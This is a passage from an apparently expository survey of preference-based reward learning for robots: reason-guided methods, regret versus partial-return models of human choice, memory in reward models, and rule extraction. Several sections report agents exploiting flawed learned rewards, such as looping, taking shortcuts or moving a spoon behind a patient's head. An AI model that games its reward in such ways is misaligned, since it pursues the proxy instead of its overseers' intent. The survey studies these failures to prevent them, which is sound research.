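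The new method, ReCouPLe, uses the reason to decide which part of a clip may explain the choice. A network turns the clip into a vector φ. A language model, which stays fixed, turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a vector ψ. The reward is the dot product φ·θ. The program then splits the clip's vector in two:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

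The first part points along the reason. The second is at right angles to it and contains everything else. Multiplying each part by θ gives its share of the reward, and the two shares add up to the total. An ordinary reward model might learn these values for the boxes:

| Box picked up | Share along the reason | Share at right angles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red (training) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
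| Small blue (training) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Large blue (test) | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Small red (test) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

*Invented values, with size along the reason and colour at right angles to it.*

This model gets the training pair right and the test pair wrong. ReCouPLe changes the training in three ways. First, the Bradley–Terry formula must predict the choice using only the share along the reason. Here those shares are 1.6 and 0.8, which gives the large red box a probability of 0.69. Second, the program penalises the squared difference between the other two shares, (1.8 − 0)² = 3.24. As training removes that difference, colour stops affecting the choice, and the large blue box wins by 1.6 to 0.8. Third, an additional term keeps the share along the reason from making up the entire reward.

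A milder version allows the shares at right angles to differ but encourages the reason to account for more of the choice. It should suit clips that differ in several relevant ways.

The formula alone doesn't ensure that the reason's direction represents size. The network has to learn what "larger" looks like from the same comparisons, so if the larger box were red in every task, the direction could represent colour instead. The experiments avoid this by using the same reason in tasks where the larger object has different colours, so that size is the simplest feature that fits them all.

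### How well ReCouPLe worked

In the first set of experiments, a simulated robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was red for picking and pulling and blue for pushing and placing. The researchers swapped the colours for the test. They compared ReCouPLe with models that learned from comparisons alone and with RFP, their adaptation of Peng and colleagues' method. Like ReCouPLe, RFP raises the preferred clip's score along the reason, but it doesn't stop other features from influencing the choice.

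| Method | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task at a time | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Comparisons, all four tasks | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| RFP | 81% | 97% | 95% | 83% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| ReCouPLe, milder version | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

*Share of test pairs ranked correctly after the colour swap, with camera images as input, from Hwang and colleagues.*

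The 5 per cent for pulling is far below chance, so that model must have relied almost entirely on colour. The gains were smaller when the models received each cube's exact size, colour and position instead of images. With four tasks, the strict version averaged 88 per cent after the swap, against 86 for comparisons alone and 82 for the milder version. With two tasks, the strict version had a larger advantage, scoring 82 per cent on picking and 94 on placing, against 60 and 82 for comparisons alone.

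The second set tested whether reasons carry over to a new task. The models learned from three tasks in which a robot moved a puck, two of them with a wall in the way, and then ranked clips of a fourth task, lifting and placing the puck without a wall. The model trained on comparisons alone and RFP both got 55 per cent right, hardly better than guessing. The strict version of ReCouPLe got 66 per cent and the milder one 63. Robots trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also did better on the new task than those trained on the alternatives, succeeding up to twice as often.

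People might not have to explain every answer. The strict version scored 78 per cent on the picking test when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, and 82 per cent when all of them did. Using 16 different wordings of the reason slightly improved its results.

But programs supplied all of these reasons, rather than people judging the clips. In the cube tasks, a program attached the reason "the cube is larger", which was always true, to every comparison. In the puck tasks, a program checked which parts of the known reward favoured the preferred clip and picked a matching sentence at random, with sentences about more important parts more likely to be picked. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. Their results show what accurate reasons can do for a reward model, but they don't show how accurate people's reasons are.

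Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected reasons from people as labels, such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path", on 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot. Their reward model learns to predict both the choice and the labels. Adding this reward to the ordinary task reward raised the robot's success rate from 67.5 to 77.5 per cent. The comparisons alone, without the reasons, might explain the improvement, because the robot with the lower rate had no human feedback.

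### Reasons in full sentences

A language model can also act on a written reason directly. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) improves a text, such as a prompt, the code for a drawing or the written formula of a molecule, without changing any model's weights. A language model revises the best text so far, and an evaluator picks the better of the two versions and adds a critique. For a drawing of a unicorn, one critique was to add a shadow to the mane. The winner becomes the new best text, and the critique goes into a record that the language model reads before its next attempt.

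The clearest test of the critiques came from designing drug-like molecules that should bind to six proteins:

| What the language model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Choice and critique | 9.91 |
| Choice only | 8.17 |
| No feedback | 8.13 |
| Critiques shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

Shuffling the critiques gave worse results than leaving them out, so their content must have mattered. The advantage over using choices alone ranged from 0.4 points on one protein to 4.8 on another. When the text was a prompt, the method beat GEPA, a specialised prompt optimiser, on two of four benchmarks and lost to it on the other two.

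The critiques came from AI models and scientific software. For the molecules, they included details of the simulated binding and comparisons with known compounds, far more than a person would write after watching a clip. But a short remark would be enough for the badge rule. If the warehouse robot works from written instructions, one critique could add "fetch the badge first" to them, though the robot would still have to follow the new instruction.

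Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) reverse the roles in *From Weights to Words*. The program proposes the reasons and the person corrects them. A language model first writes reasons for choosing between many pairs of options and condenses them into ten dimensions, such as "emotional depth" and "action intensity" for films. The program finds a direction in its vector space for each dimension. After every choice, it shows the person three statements about what it would infer, such as that the person loves emotional films. Some participants could keep or remove each statement, and others could move it along a five-level scale. The program then adjusted its estimates towards the edited statements.

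About 450 people took part in each of two experiments, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, and everyone made 20 choices.

| Change in the model | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding keep-or-remove edits | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding edits on the five-level scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

*Change in the accuracy of predicted choices, in percentage points, from Wojtowicz and colleagues. The last two rows are relative to a model that already uses the named dimensions.*

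The edits helped most when the program had seen only a few choices. The named dimensions gave the largest gain, but that gain didn't depend entirely on the names, since a standard statistical method that finds ten unnamed dimensions predicted choices about as well for films and somewhat less well for dilemmas. The experiments involved single choices, so they don't show how well people could edit a program's account of behaviour over time.

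### Can people say why they chose?

The most serious objection is that people may invent their reasons afterwards. The film experiment gives this some support. People who could keep or remove statements preferred the profile that included their edits, although it predicted their choices no better.

In an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, described in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned its position as a reason. Wu ran a similar test on the kind of judgements used to train chatbots. Fifty people picked the better of two answers and had to justify their choice. Four times each, the page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in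 the rejected answer.

This shows that people can sincerely justify a choice they never made, but not that their ordinary reasons are usually wrong. Some of the justifications in Wu's study still fitted the original choice. Reasons also led to cars that the students preferred and improved predictions in three of the four editing conditions, which we would not expect if people had simply made them up.

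The danger also depends on what the person knows. Someone who has the badge rule in mind before watching a clip doesn't need to reconstruct a reason afterwards, but someone who simply finds one carry nicer may have to. Wu suggests asking people for their criteria before they choose. People can also decline to give a reason. In one of Basu and colleagues' simulations, allowing "I don't know" raised the probability the program assigned to nearly correct weights from 0.6 to 0.8.

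Even a trainer who gives an honest reason may leave something out, and several of these methods treat the omission as information. If a trainer marks the badge and forgets the tray, EXPAND teaches the robot that the tray doesn't matter in that situation. Peng and colleagues limit this error by swapping only the values that appear in the current pair, instead of assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters. The question about driving features is even safer, because naming one feature only makes some weights more likely than others. With these more cautious methods, the program learns less from each answer.

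### When the agent has no concept for the reason

A reason is useful only if the agent can represent what it refers to. The driving and mushroom studies relied on features that designers had chosen, EXPAND relied on an object detector, and the named qualities relied on clips that engineers had put in order. ReCouPLe accepts any sentence, and the language model will turn it into a vector, but the clips may not differ along that vector.

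ReCouPLe adds up the vectors of a clip's individual steps, so it can lose their order, as the averaging system of Yang, Hsu and colleagues does. Under the badge rule, for example, the reason "it fetched the badge first" may not distinguish a correct delivery from one in the wrong order, unless each observation records whether the robot has the badge. If it doesn't, the Bradley–Terry formula gives each clip a probability of 0.5, however often people repeat the reason.

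## Whether comparisons alone can convey a rule

In the 2017 experiments, contractors apparently taught the Ant robot to stay upright by only choosing between clips, so comparisons can convey at least some rules that people could have stated. But a single frame shows whether the robot is upright, whereas the badge rule depends on what happened earlier. To learn such a rule from comparisons, a robot needs enough answers, a reward model that can represent the rule, and clips that distinguish the rule from other explanations of the answers.

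### How many answers a rule needs

Hwang and colleagues write that a choice between two clips conveys "at most a single bit of information". An answer can therefore at best halve the number of remaining possibilities.

Suppose the warehouse robot and its owners share a vocabulary of 20 yes/no facts, such as "has the badge" and "carries vials", and the robot knows that the rule has the form "A and B must hold, unless C does". There are 190 ways to choose the pair A and B, and 18 facts left for C, which makes 3,420 candidate rules. Eleven answers can distinguish at most 2,048 candidates and twelve at most 4,096, so the owners must give at least 12. If a tenth of their answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assume, 5 per cent are wrong. Each answer then conveys about 0.71 bits, and the minimum rises to about 17.

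At the speed of the 2017 contractors, 17 answers would take about a minute. But 17 answers are enough only if each question splits the remaining candidates in half, and pairs of clips from a robot's own behaviour rarely do this.

The minimum is this low mainly because the vocabulary is shared and the form of the rule is known. With 1,000 facts instead of 20, there would be nearly 500 million candidates, but the minimum would rise only from 12 answers to 29. Dropping the assumption about the rule's form would raise it far more. Twenty yes/no facts can combine into 1,048,576 situations, and an arbitrary rule could allow or forbid each one separately, so identifying the rule could take over a million answers. A reward model that learns from camera images starts without even the 20 facts. It can still learn from a few hundred answers if it happens to favour the right kind of pattern, but the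 answers don't guarantee that it will.

### Why a sum of rewards loses the order

Suppose the robot starts in a corridor between the front desk and the cold room. In the first clip, it goes to the desk, picks up the badge, comes back, enters the cold room and comes back. In the second clip, it makes the same two trips in the opposite order. If its observations don't record whether it has the badge, both clips contain exactly the same steps.

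Let D be the total reward for the trip to the desk and C the total for the trip to the cold room. The 2017 formula compares D + C with C + D. These sums are always equal, so the model gives each clip a probability of 0.5, even if everyone prefers the first. Collecting more answers or using a larger network won't change this. Neither will assuming that people judge by regret, if the model still adds up one number per step and those numbers ignore history.

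Discounting breaks the tie, but in an unhelpful way. Christiano and colleagues left discounting out of their formula. They interpret this as assuming that people don't care when something happens within a clip, though they consider discounting a reasonable alternative. Suppose the second trip counts 0.9 times as much as the first. The clips are then worth D + 0.9C and C + 0.9D, and the model can match people's choices by making D larger than C. But two trips to the desk would be worth D + 0.9D, which is more than either clip, so the robot would do best to keep visiting the desk and never enter the cold room.

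A hand-written reward that depends only on the latest step has the same limits. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, cite a 2021 paper by David Abel and colleagues for the result that such rewards can't express every task. For example, suppose the owners don't mind which side the robot drives on, as long as it uses the same side in both of its aisles. Write L₁ and R₁ for the rewards for driving on the left and right in the first aisle, and L₂ and R₂ for the second. The two consistent choices earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, while the two mixed choices earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Each pair adds up to L₁ + R₁ + L₂ + R₂, so the consistent choices can't both beat both mixed ones. The owners could use such a reward to make the robot always drive on the left, but not to let it choose a side and keep to it.

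Memory solves both problems. Someone who knows that the badge matters can add an entry for it to the observation. Otherwise, the reward model has to learn what to remember.

### Reward models with memory

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) tests this on a task much like the badge rule. An agent that sees only its own position earns rewards in a treasure zone, but only after passing through another zone to collect a key. The paper's reward models use an *LSTM*, a neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next, and here that memory is just two numbers.

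A model without memory predicted the total reward of a run with a mean squared error of 7.76, while three versions with memory had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. In the version that predicted individual rewards best, the two numbers in its memory separated situations with the key from situations without it, although nobody had told the model that there was a key. The researchers also gave these numbers to the agent, because where it should go next depends on whether it has the key.

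However, a program gave the models the exact total reward of each run, which is much more informative than a comparison. The models tolerated errors in the labels fairly well. In nearly all the tests, the researchers had to swap at least 30 per cent of the labels before the best version did as badly as the model without memory did with correct labels.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) used real comparisons in *Preference Transformer*, answering between 100 and 1,000 questions per task themselves. Their model calculates the reward at each step from all the steps so far in the clip. It also weights each step, so that a decisive moment can count for more than the rest.

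| Reward model | Mazes | Running and hopping | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| LSTM memory, equal weights | 24 | 71 | 69 |
| Preference Transformer | 49 | 84 | 75 |
| True reward | 59 | 84 | 79 |

*Average scores over eight runs, from Kim and colleagues. In the first two columns, 100 is an expert's score. The last column shows success rates in per cent.*

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTM hardly improved on the model without memory in the mazes and did worse on the robot arm. The weights or the different type of network must have contributed too. The double backflip is a better test of memory. Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to turn over twice in each jump, which an agent with a memoryless reward failed to learn. People had conveyed a short rule about history, "turn over twice before landing", without stating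 it.

A delivery, unlike a jump, may be too long to fit into one clip. During training, Preference Transformer uses only as many past steps as one clip contains, so it would not account for a badge that the robot fetched before the clip began. The robot's policy would also need a memory, as the agent looking for the key did.

### What clips of equal length leave open

Comparisons between equally long clips can't determine the overall level of the reward, and memory doesn't help. That level can affect what the robot does if its actions determine when a run ends.

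Suppose a reward model has learned the badge rule correctly. It gives 1 for entering the cold room with the badge, −1 for entering without it, and 0 for everything else. A run ends when the robot enters the cold room, or after 500 steps if it never does. The table shows what happens if the model adds a constant to each step:

| Constant per step | With the badge, 100 steps | Without the badge, 40 steps | Wandering, 500 steps |
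|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| +0.02 | 3 | −0.2 | 10 |
| −0.05 | −4 | −3 | −25 |

All three versions predict the same choices between equally long clips, but the robot follows the rule under the first, never delivers anything under the second, and takes the forbidden shortcut under the third. Setting the average reward to zero, as the 2017 method does, selects one of these versions without evidence about which is right.

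People can narrow down the constant by comparing whole runs of different lengths. If the model has to rank the proper trip above both the shortcut and the wandering, the constant must lie between about −0.033 and 0.0025. Alternatively, designers can make all runs the same length.

### When no scores fit the choices

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that each clip has a single score and that differences between scores explain people's choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when this assumption fails, training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to people's actual choice probabilities. Closeness here means low KL divergence, with more weight on pairs that people compare more often.

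The best-fitting model can still be badly wrong. Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer carry A to carry B because it is smoother, 90 per cent prefer B to C because it is faster, and 90 per cent prefer C to A because it is quieter. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting model gives every carry the same score, as though nobody had a preference. If they never compare C with A, the model scores A above B by ln 9, or about 2.2, and B above C by the same amount. It then predicts that 99 per cent would choose A over C, when 90 per cent would choose C.

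More data won't correct such an error. Pukdee and colleagues generated artificial choices that no set of scores could explain. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the best available ones, but the predicted probabilities were still wrong by an average of 6.6 percentage points. When the choices did fit the assumption, the average error was 2.8 points.

They also show that the model can represent people's choices if the preferred and rejected items come from two independent sources, such as one program that writes good answers and another that writes bad ones. It may not fit if someone produces the better item by editing the worse one. This is awkward for teaching rules, since an obvious way to isolate the badge rule is to change only the visit to the desk in a recorded delivery.

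The comparisons must also connect the kinds of behaviour that matter. If people only compare proper deliveries with each other and shortcuts with each other, their choices don't determine how the two groups rank. Pukdee and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. They trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four collections of chatbot answers and tested them all on general instructions. Models trained on two safety-focused collections predicted 74 and 75 per cent of choices correctly. A model trained on a third collection, which was better connected to the test questions, reached 78 per cent, and one trained on the collection the test came from reached 82 per cent.

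### Accurate predictions for the wrong reasons

A reward model can predict people's choices very well without learning why they made them. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. The comparisons came from a simulated teacher, and the models could observe everything needed to work out the true reward.

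| Task | Choices predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

*From Tien and colleagues, with success rates averaged over three runs.*

The learned rewards scored the failed behaviour higher than the behaviour of agents trained on the true reward, so the failures came from the learned rewards rather than the reinforcement learning. On the feeding task, almost all the recorded movements brought the spoon towards the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of reducing its distance to the mouth, so the robot sometimes moved the spoon behind the patient's head. On the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun, because fast movement happened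 to correlate with slightly higher rewards in the recordings.

The scratching task is the closest to a stated rule. A movement counts as a scratch if the tool touches the right place, has moved a minimum distance since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model had the information needed to check these conditions, including what had happened one step earlier. It still failed to learn the movement when Tien and colleagues gave it more comparisons and a larger network and removed irrelevant inputs. Performance improved greatly when they added one input recording whether the robot had just scratched. The comparisons were enough once the model had the right term, as in the counting example.

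The reward model's input must also include whatever people's judgements depend on. In another test of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the reward model could observe the food, but only 4 per cent of the time when it couldn't. In the second case, the robot still brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent given the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food.

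*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of mistake *reward confusion*. It could easily happen with the badge rule, because deliveries that go past the desk take longer. A model could predict nearly all the owners' choices by scoring longer deliveries higher, and the robot would then learn to take longer than necessary. To prevent this, the owners would have to compare a slow delivery without the badge to a quick one with it.

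Tien and colleagues collected all the comparisons before training the robots. A judge who kept comparing clips during training could have rejected those with the spoon behind the patient's head, just as a judge could have rejected the endless rallies in Pong. The researchers instead tried penalizing the robots for departing from familiar behaviour, but this made performance worse.

### Rules that people can read

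If comparisons have conveyed a rule, a program should be able to write it out. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) uses a *decision tree* as the reward model. The tree asks a series of yes/no questions about the current step, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 1.16, and each final branch has its own reward. To build the tree, the program estimates a score for each run from the comparisons and spreads it evenly over the run's steps. It then looks for questions that separate high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones, and finally removes the questions that add too little.

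With about 600 answers per task, or roughly an hour of human time, learning from comparisons sometimes recovered a rule almost exactly. In one maze, the food lay in the corner where both coordinates were at least 8. After learning from a simulated teacher, the tree gave its highest reward where the first coordinate was at least 7.95 and the second at least 8.06.

When 62 people compared recorded runs, agents trained on their combined answers learned to land a spacecraft and balance a pendulum, but not to drive a car to its goal or finish the maze. Most recorded runs that entered the top third of the maze went on to the food, so the tree rewarded the whole top third. In the car task, the tree penalised leaving a narrow corridor and gave some reward for facing away from the goal.

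The tree at least made these mistakes easy to find. In a later test, one person gave feedback while the agent was learning. Spreading the same number of answers over more of the training corrected the maze rule and produced a sensible rule for the spacecraft, with a penalty for descending faster than a certain speed. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) applies the same kind of tree to flying and uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the scores.

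A tree like this has no memory, so it can express the badge rule only if someone has already included the badge among its inputs. REMAP, the method of Hsiung and colleagues, can learn rules about order. It asks which of two sequences of events is better, and from the answers it builds an automaton, which it can convert into a reward machine like those that people write by hand. For the badge rule, it might work as follows:

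1. At first, "nothing has happened" and "fetched the badge" look the same, because neither sequence has earned anything.
2. The program adds "entered the cold room" to both and asks the teacher to compare them.
3. The teacher prefers the sequence with the badge, so the program gives the two histories separate states.
4. When the answers fit together, the program proposes a complete machine. The teacher either accepts it or supplies a sequence that the machine gets wrong, together with the correct value.

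Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP with a simulated teacher on 14 tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail or collecting materials in a certain order. REMAP recovered the correct machine every time when the teacher could check proposals exactly. In another version, the teacher checks only a random sample of sequences. To be 95 per cent sure that the machine misclassifies at most one sequence in a hundred, the first check needs 369 sequences and later checks need more. This version became more reliable in the tests as the samples grew.

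This is the strongest evidence that comparisons can teach an order of events, but REMAP doesn't learn from comparisons alone. The program and the teacher have to share a list of events, the teacher's answers must never contradict each other, and the teacher has to notice when a proposed machine is wrong. An owner who could do all that could probably have stated the badge rule at the start. Comparisons also require more questions. By the formula Hsiung and colleagues fitted to their results, ranking 1,000 sequences takes about 1,460 comparisons, while a teacher who could state each sequence's value would answer only 1,000 questions. They describe a 2023 method by Shah and colleagues that chooses between the two kinds of question according to how demanding each is. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) takes a related approach to goals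 written in temporal logic.

### Rules in ordinary words

Language models already have a large vocabulary, so they can propose explanations of people's choices in plain English. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts from a set of comparisons and looks for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices. One model suggests principles, a program keeps one from each group of similar principles, and a test on the comparisons removes those that don't help. The measure of success is *agreement*, the percentage of the original choices that the language model reproduces when it follows the list. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) similarly works out criteria from individual pairs and condenses them into a small set.

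A list of principles can closely match people's choices without containing the rule they had in mind. "Prefer longer deliveries" may reproduce the owners' choices almost as well as the badge rule does. A search for high agreement can also miss a strict rule that rarely applies. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) therefore separates a principle's *coverage*, the share of comparisons to which it applies, from its *accuracy*, the share of those comparisons in which it picks the preferred option.

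Suppose the owners make 200 comparisons, and the badge decides 20 of them. The badge rule covers 10 per cent of the comparisons and gets 19 of those 20 right, an accuracy of 95 per cent. The principle "prefer the faster delivery" applies to the other 180 and gets 108 right, an accuracy of 60 per cent. If the model guesses whenever a principle doesn't apply, the badge rule reproduces about 109 of the 200 choices and the speed principle about 118. A program that could keep only one principle would keep the one about speed, and the robot would have a reason to skip the desk. The owners could read the result and add the badge rule themselves, but then they would be stating the rule directly.

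## Whether people compare behaviour in the way the algorithms assume

Someone who knows the badge rule will probably prefer a clip of the warehouse robot heading for the front desk to one of it heading straight for the cold room, even if both clips end before the robot arrives. The 2017 method treats that preference as evidence that the steps in the first clip earn more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people usually judge instead how good the agent's decisions were, given what it could have done.

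### Two ways to read a choice

The 2017 method assumes that people compare clips by *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within each clip. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the difference between two clips' sums into the probability that a person prefers one clip to the other.

Knox and colleagues propose *regret* instead, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, the regret G of a clip is

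G = V*(start) − (R + V*(end)),

where V* is the highest return the agent could still get from a state. People then tend to prefer the clip with less regret:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(G₁ − G₂)).

In Knox and colleagues' main example, an agent loses 1 for every step it takes to reach a goal. Two clips each last two steps. In one, the agent moves towards the goal, and in the other it moves away. If the goal is four steps away at the start of both clips, the calculation is as follows:

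| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward within the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best possible return afterwards | −2 | −6 |
| Regret | −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 | −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4 |

The partial return model scores the two clips equally, so it gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The regret model gives the clip that moves towards the goal a probability of 0.98, which is closer to how most people would choose.

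Partial return also ignores danger that hasn't yet done any harm. A car speeding towards a brick wall has lost nothing so far, so its clip scores higher than one in which a car escapes the same crash with a scrape. Luck can inflate the score too, since a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return even though buying the ticket was a bad decision.

The two models agree if both clips start in the same state and run until the task ends, and if actions have predictable results. The dispute is therefore mostly about short clips, in which people have to consider what might happen next.

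### What people did in the 2022 study

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who first learned to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road. Coins earned a small amount and roadblocks cost a small amount. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

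Because everyone had learned the same rewards, the researchers could calculate the partial return and regret of each clip and see which predicted the answers better. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which means they typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent. Regret fitted better, but neither model predicted single answers well. The task may have put regret at a disadvantage, because the researchers had made bad moves easy to spot but the best route hard to find.

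With about 180 comparisons or more, the rewards learned under both models always led to near-optimal driving, though those learned under the regret model usually performed slightly better. With 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often.

The researchers had collected extra comparisons, in which one clip ended early, solely to improve the partial return model's results. Without these comparisons, the model produced a van that drove worse than one choosing its moves at random.

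### What unlimited answers could reveal

Partial return needed those extra clips because comparisons between equally long clips leave the overall level of the reward undetermined. Regret doesn't have this problem. If the van gained 1 per step instead of losing 1, regret would predict different choices, because driving towards the destination would be a mistake.

Knox and colleagues prove that regret is *identifiable*, meaning that people's answers determine which policies are best if they answer according to regret and compare all possible clips of a given length an unlimited number of times. The best clips have zero regret and all others have more, so the clips that no other clip beats show the best actions in every state.

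They also show that partial return can fail even when people never make mistakes. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. A person who judges outcomes prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so these answers can't show whether the agent should gamble, however many are collected. A person who judges decisions prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and prefers playing safe when the prize is 9.

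This failure occurs only when people answer without mistakes. If they make more mistakes when two rewards are close, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, how often they make mistakes shows how large the difference is, but the problem with the level of the reward remains. The proof for regret also assumes that the reward depends only on the current step, so the badge still has to be part of the state.

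### Treating a judgement as a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why methods based on partial return work even if people judge decisions. When a program fits a sum of step-by-step numbers to such judgements, it learns estimates of the optimal advantage but then uses them as rewards.

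Treating learned advantages as rewards is often harmless because the best action in any state has an optimal advantage of exactly 0 and every worse action has a negative one. An agent that maximises the sum of these advantages can't do better than 0, and it gets 0 by taking the best action every time. Learning may even be faster, since each advantage already reflects future rewards. In simulated grid worlds, a standard algorithm needed less practice with the learned advantages than with the true reward.

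Small errors in the estimates can do much more damage. If the program scores the best action 0.01 instead of 0 in every state, a robot can gain 0.2 per lap by circling a table in 20 steps, without ever finishing its delivery. If every loop has a negative total, the robot has a reason to end the run, which is a mistake if its job is to keep patrolling.

Knox and colleagues compared adding up the learned numbers with choosing the action with the highest number. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those the totals around loops correctly predicted which would do better. Including the steps after a run ends, when nothing more happens, moved the estimates closer to 0 but didn't remove the errors. The worlds were small and the answers simulated, so the proportion of harmful cases could be quite different for a real robot.

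This would explain why rewarding progress helped the Atari agent on Enduro but left it repeating the same movement on Montezuma's Revenge. People seem to have judged decisions in both games, but in Montezuma's Revenge the agent could collect the resulting reward repeatedly.

Choosing the action with the highest score at each step avoids the loops, and contrastive preference learning does something similar by training the policy directly. Chatbot training also mostly avoids them, because it treats each answer as a single action and doesn't add up rewards over a conversation. If people judge answers by partial return, this amounts to ignoring everything after the answer. But if they judge by regret, their preferences already take later turns into account, so developers don't need to assume that those turns don't matter.

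### Judging by what the agent can do

Regret compares the agent with a perfect one, but people may have a less capable agent in mind. For example, a short road along a cliff is the best choice for a perfect driver, but a driver who sometimes swerves should take the longer road inland. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) account for this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) by replacing the optimal advantage with the advantage the agent would have if it behaved as the person expects.

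In a test of whether expectations matter, some people watched a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying the law, and others watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. Those who had seen the crashes chose the more cautious drive more often (p = 0.015). The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.31, means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the probability that the one who saw the crashes is the more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other person is.

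The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants and only the answers they were extremely confident about. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. Still, the result agrees with the virtual dog experiment that motivated COACH, in which how people judged a step depended on what the dog had done before.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes another alternative, in which people add the reward within a clip to the reward they expect afterwards. Those expectations may be wrong, but the paper shows that an agent can still infer people's goals from such choices, whatever they believe about the future.

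### Changing the people instead of the formula

Developers could also ask people to answer in the way their algorithm expects. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. Others practised calculating one of these measures with feedback, then compared clips of either the same task or a new one set in space. For another group, only the question changed, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

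| What changed | Model | Ordinary answers | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on the screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
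| Wording of the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

*Share of answers that match the model if people always choose the clip it favours, from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.*

Regret fitted the ordinary answers better in all four experiments, which supports the 2022 result but left less room for training to improve the fit. Training for regret had no effect on the new task. The researchers suspect fatigue, because these participants found it harder to concentrate than those trained for partial return. Participants also agreed more with what they had learned about regret. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who trained and tested on the same task rated their agreement at 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return.

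Showing people the numbers isn't practical, because developers would need to know the reward already. Training people is practical, but the results come from only ten people per group, and the researchers excluded a much larger share of some groups than of others for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention. They removed 9 of 19 people from the group trained for partial return and 9 of 19 from its comparison group, but only 1 of 11 from the group trained for regret. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

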